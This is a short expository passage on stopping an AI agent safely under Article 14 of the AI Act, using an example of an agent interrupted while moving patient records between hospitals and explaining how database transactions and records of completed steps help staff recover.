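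Stopping an agent safely also takes preparation. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that, where appropriate, the people who oversee a high-risk system can halt it "in a safe state". If someone stops an agent halfway through moving patient records between two hospitals, some records may end up in neither place. Database engineers solved this problem with transactions, which either finish completely or undo every step. The hospitals could use transactions too if one system controlled both databases. If the agent has also cancelled appointments and written to patients, staff will need to know which steps it completed before they can put things right.
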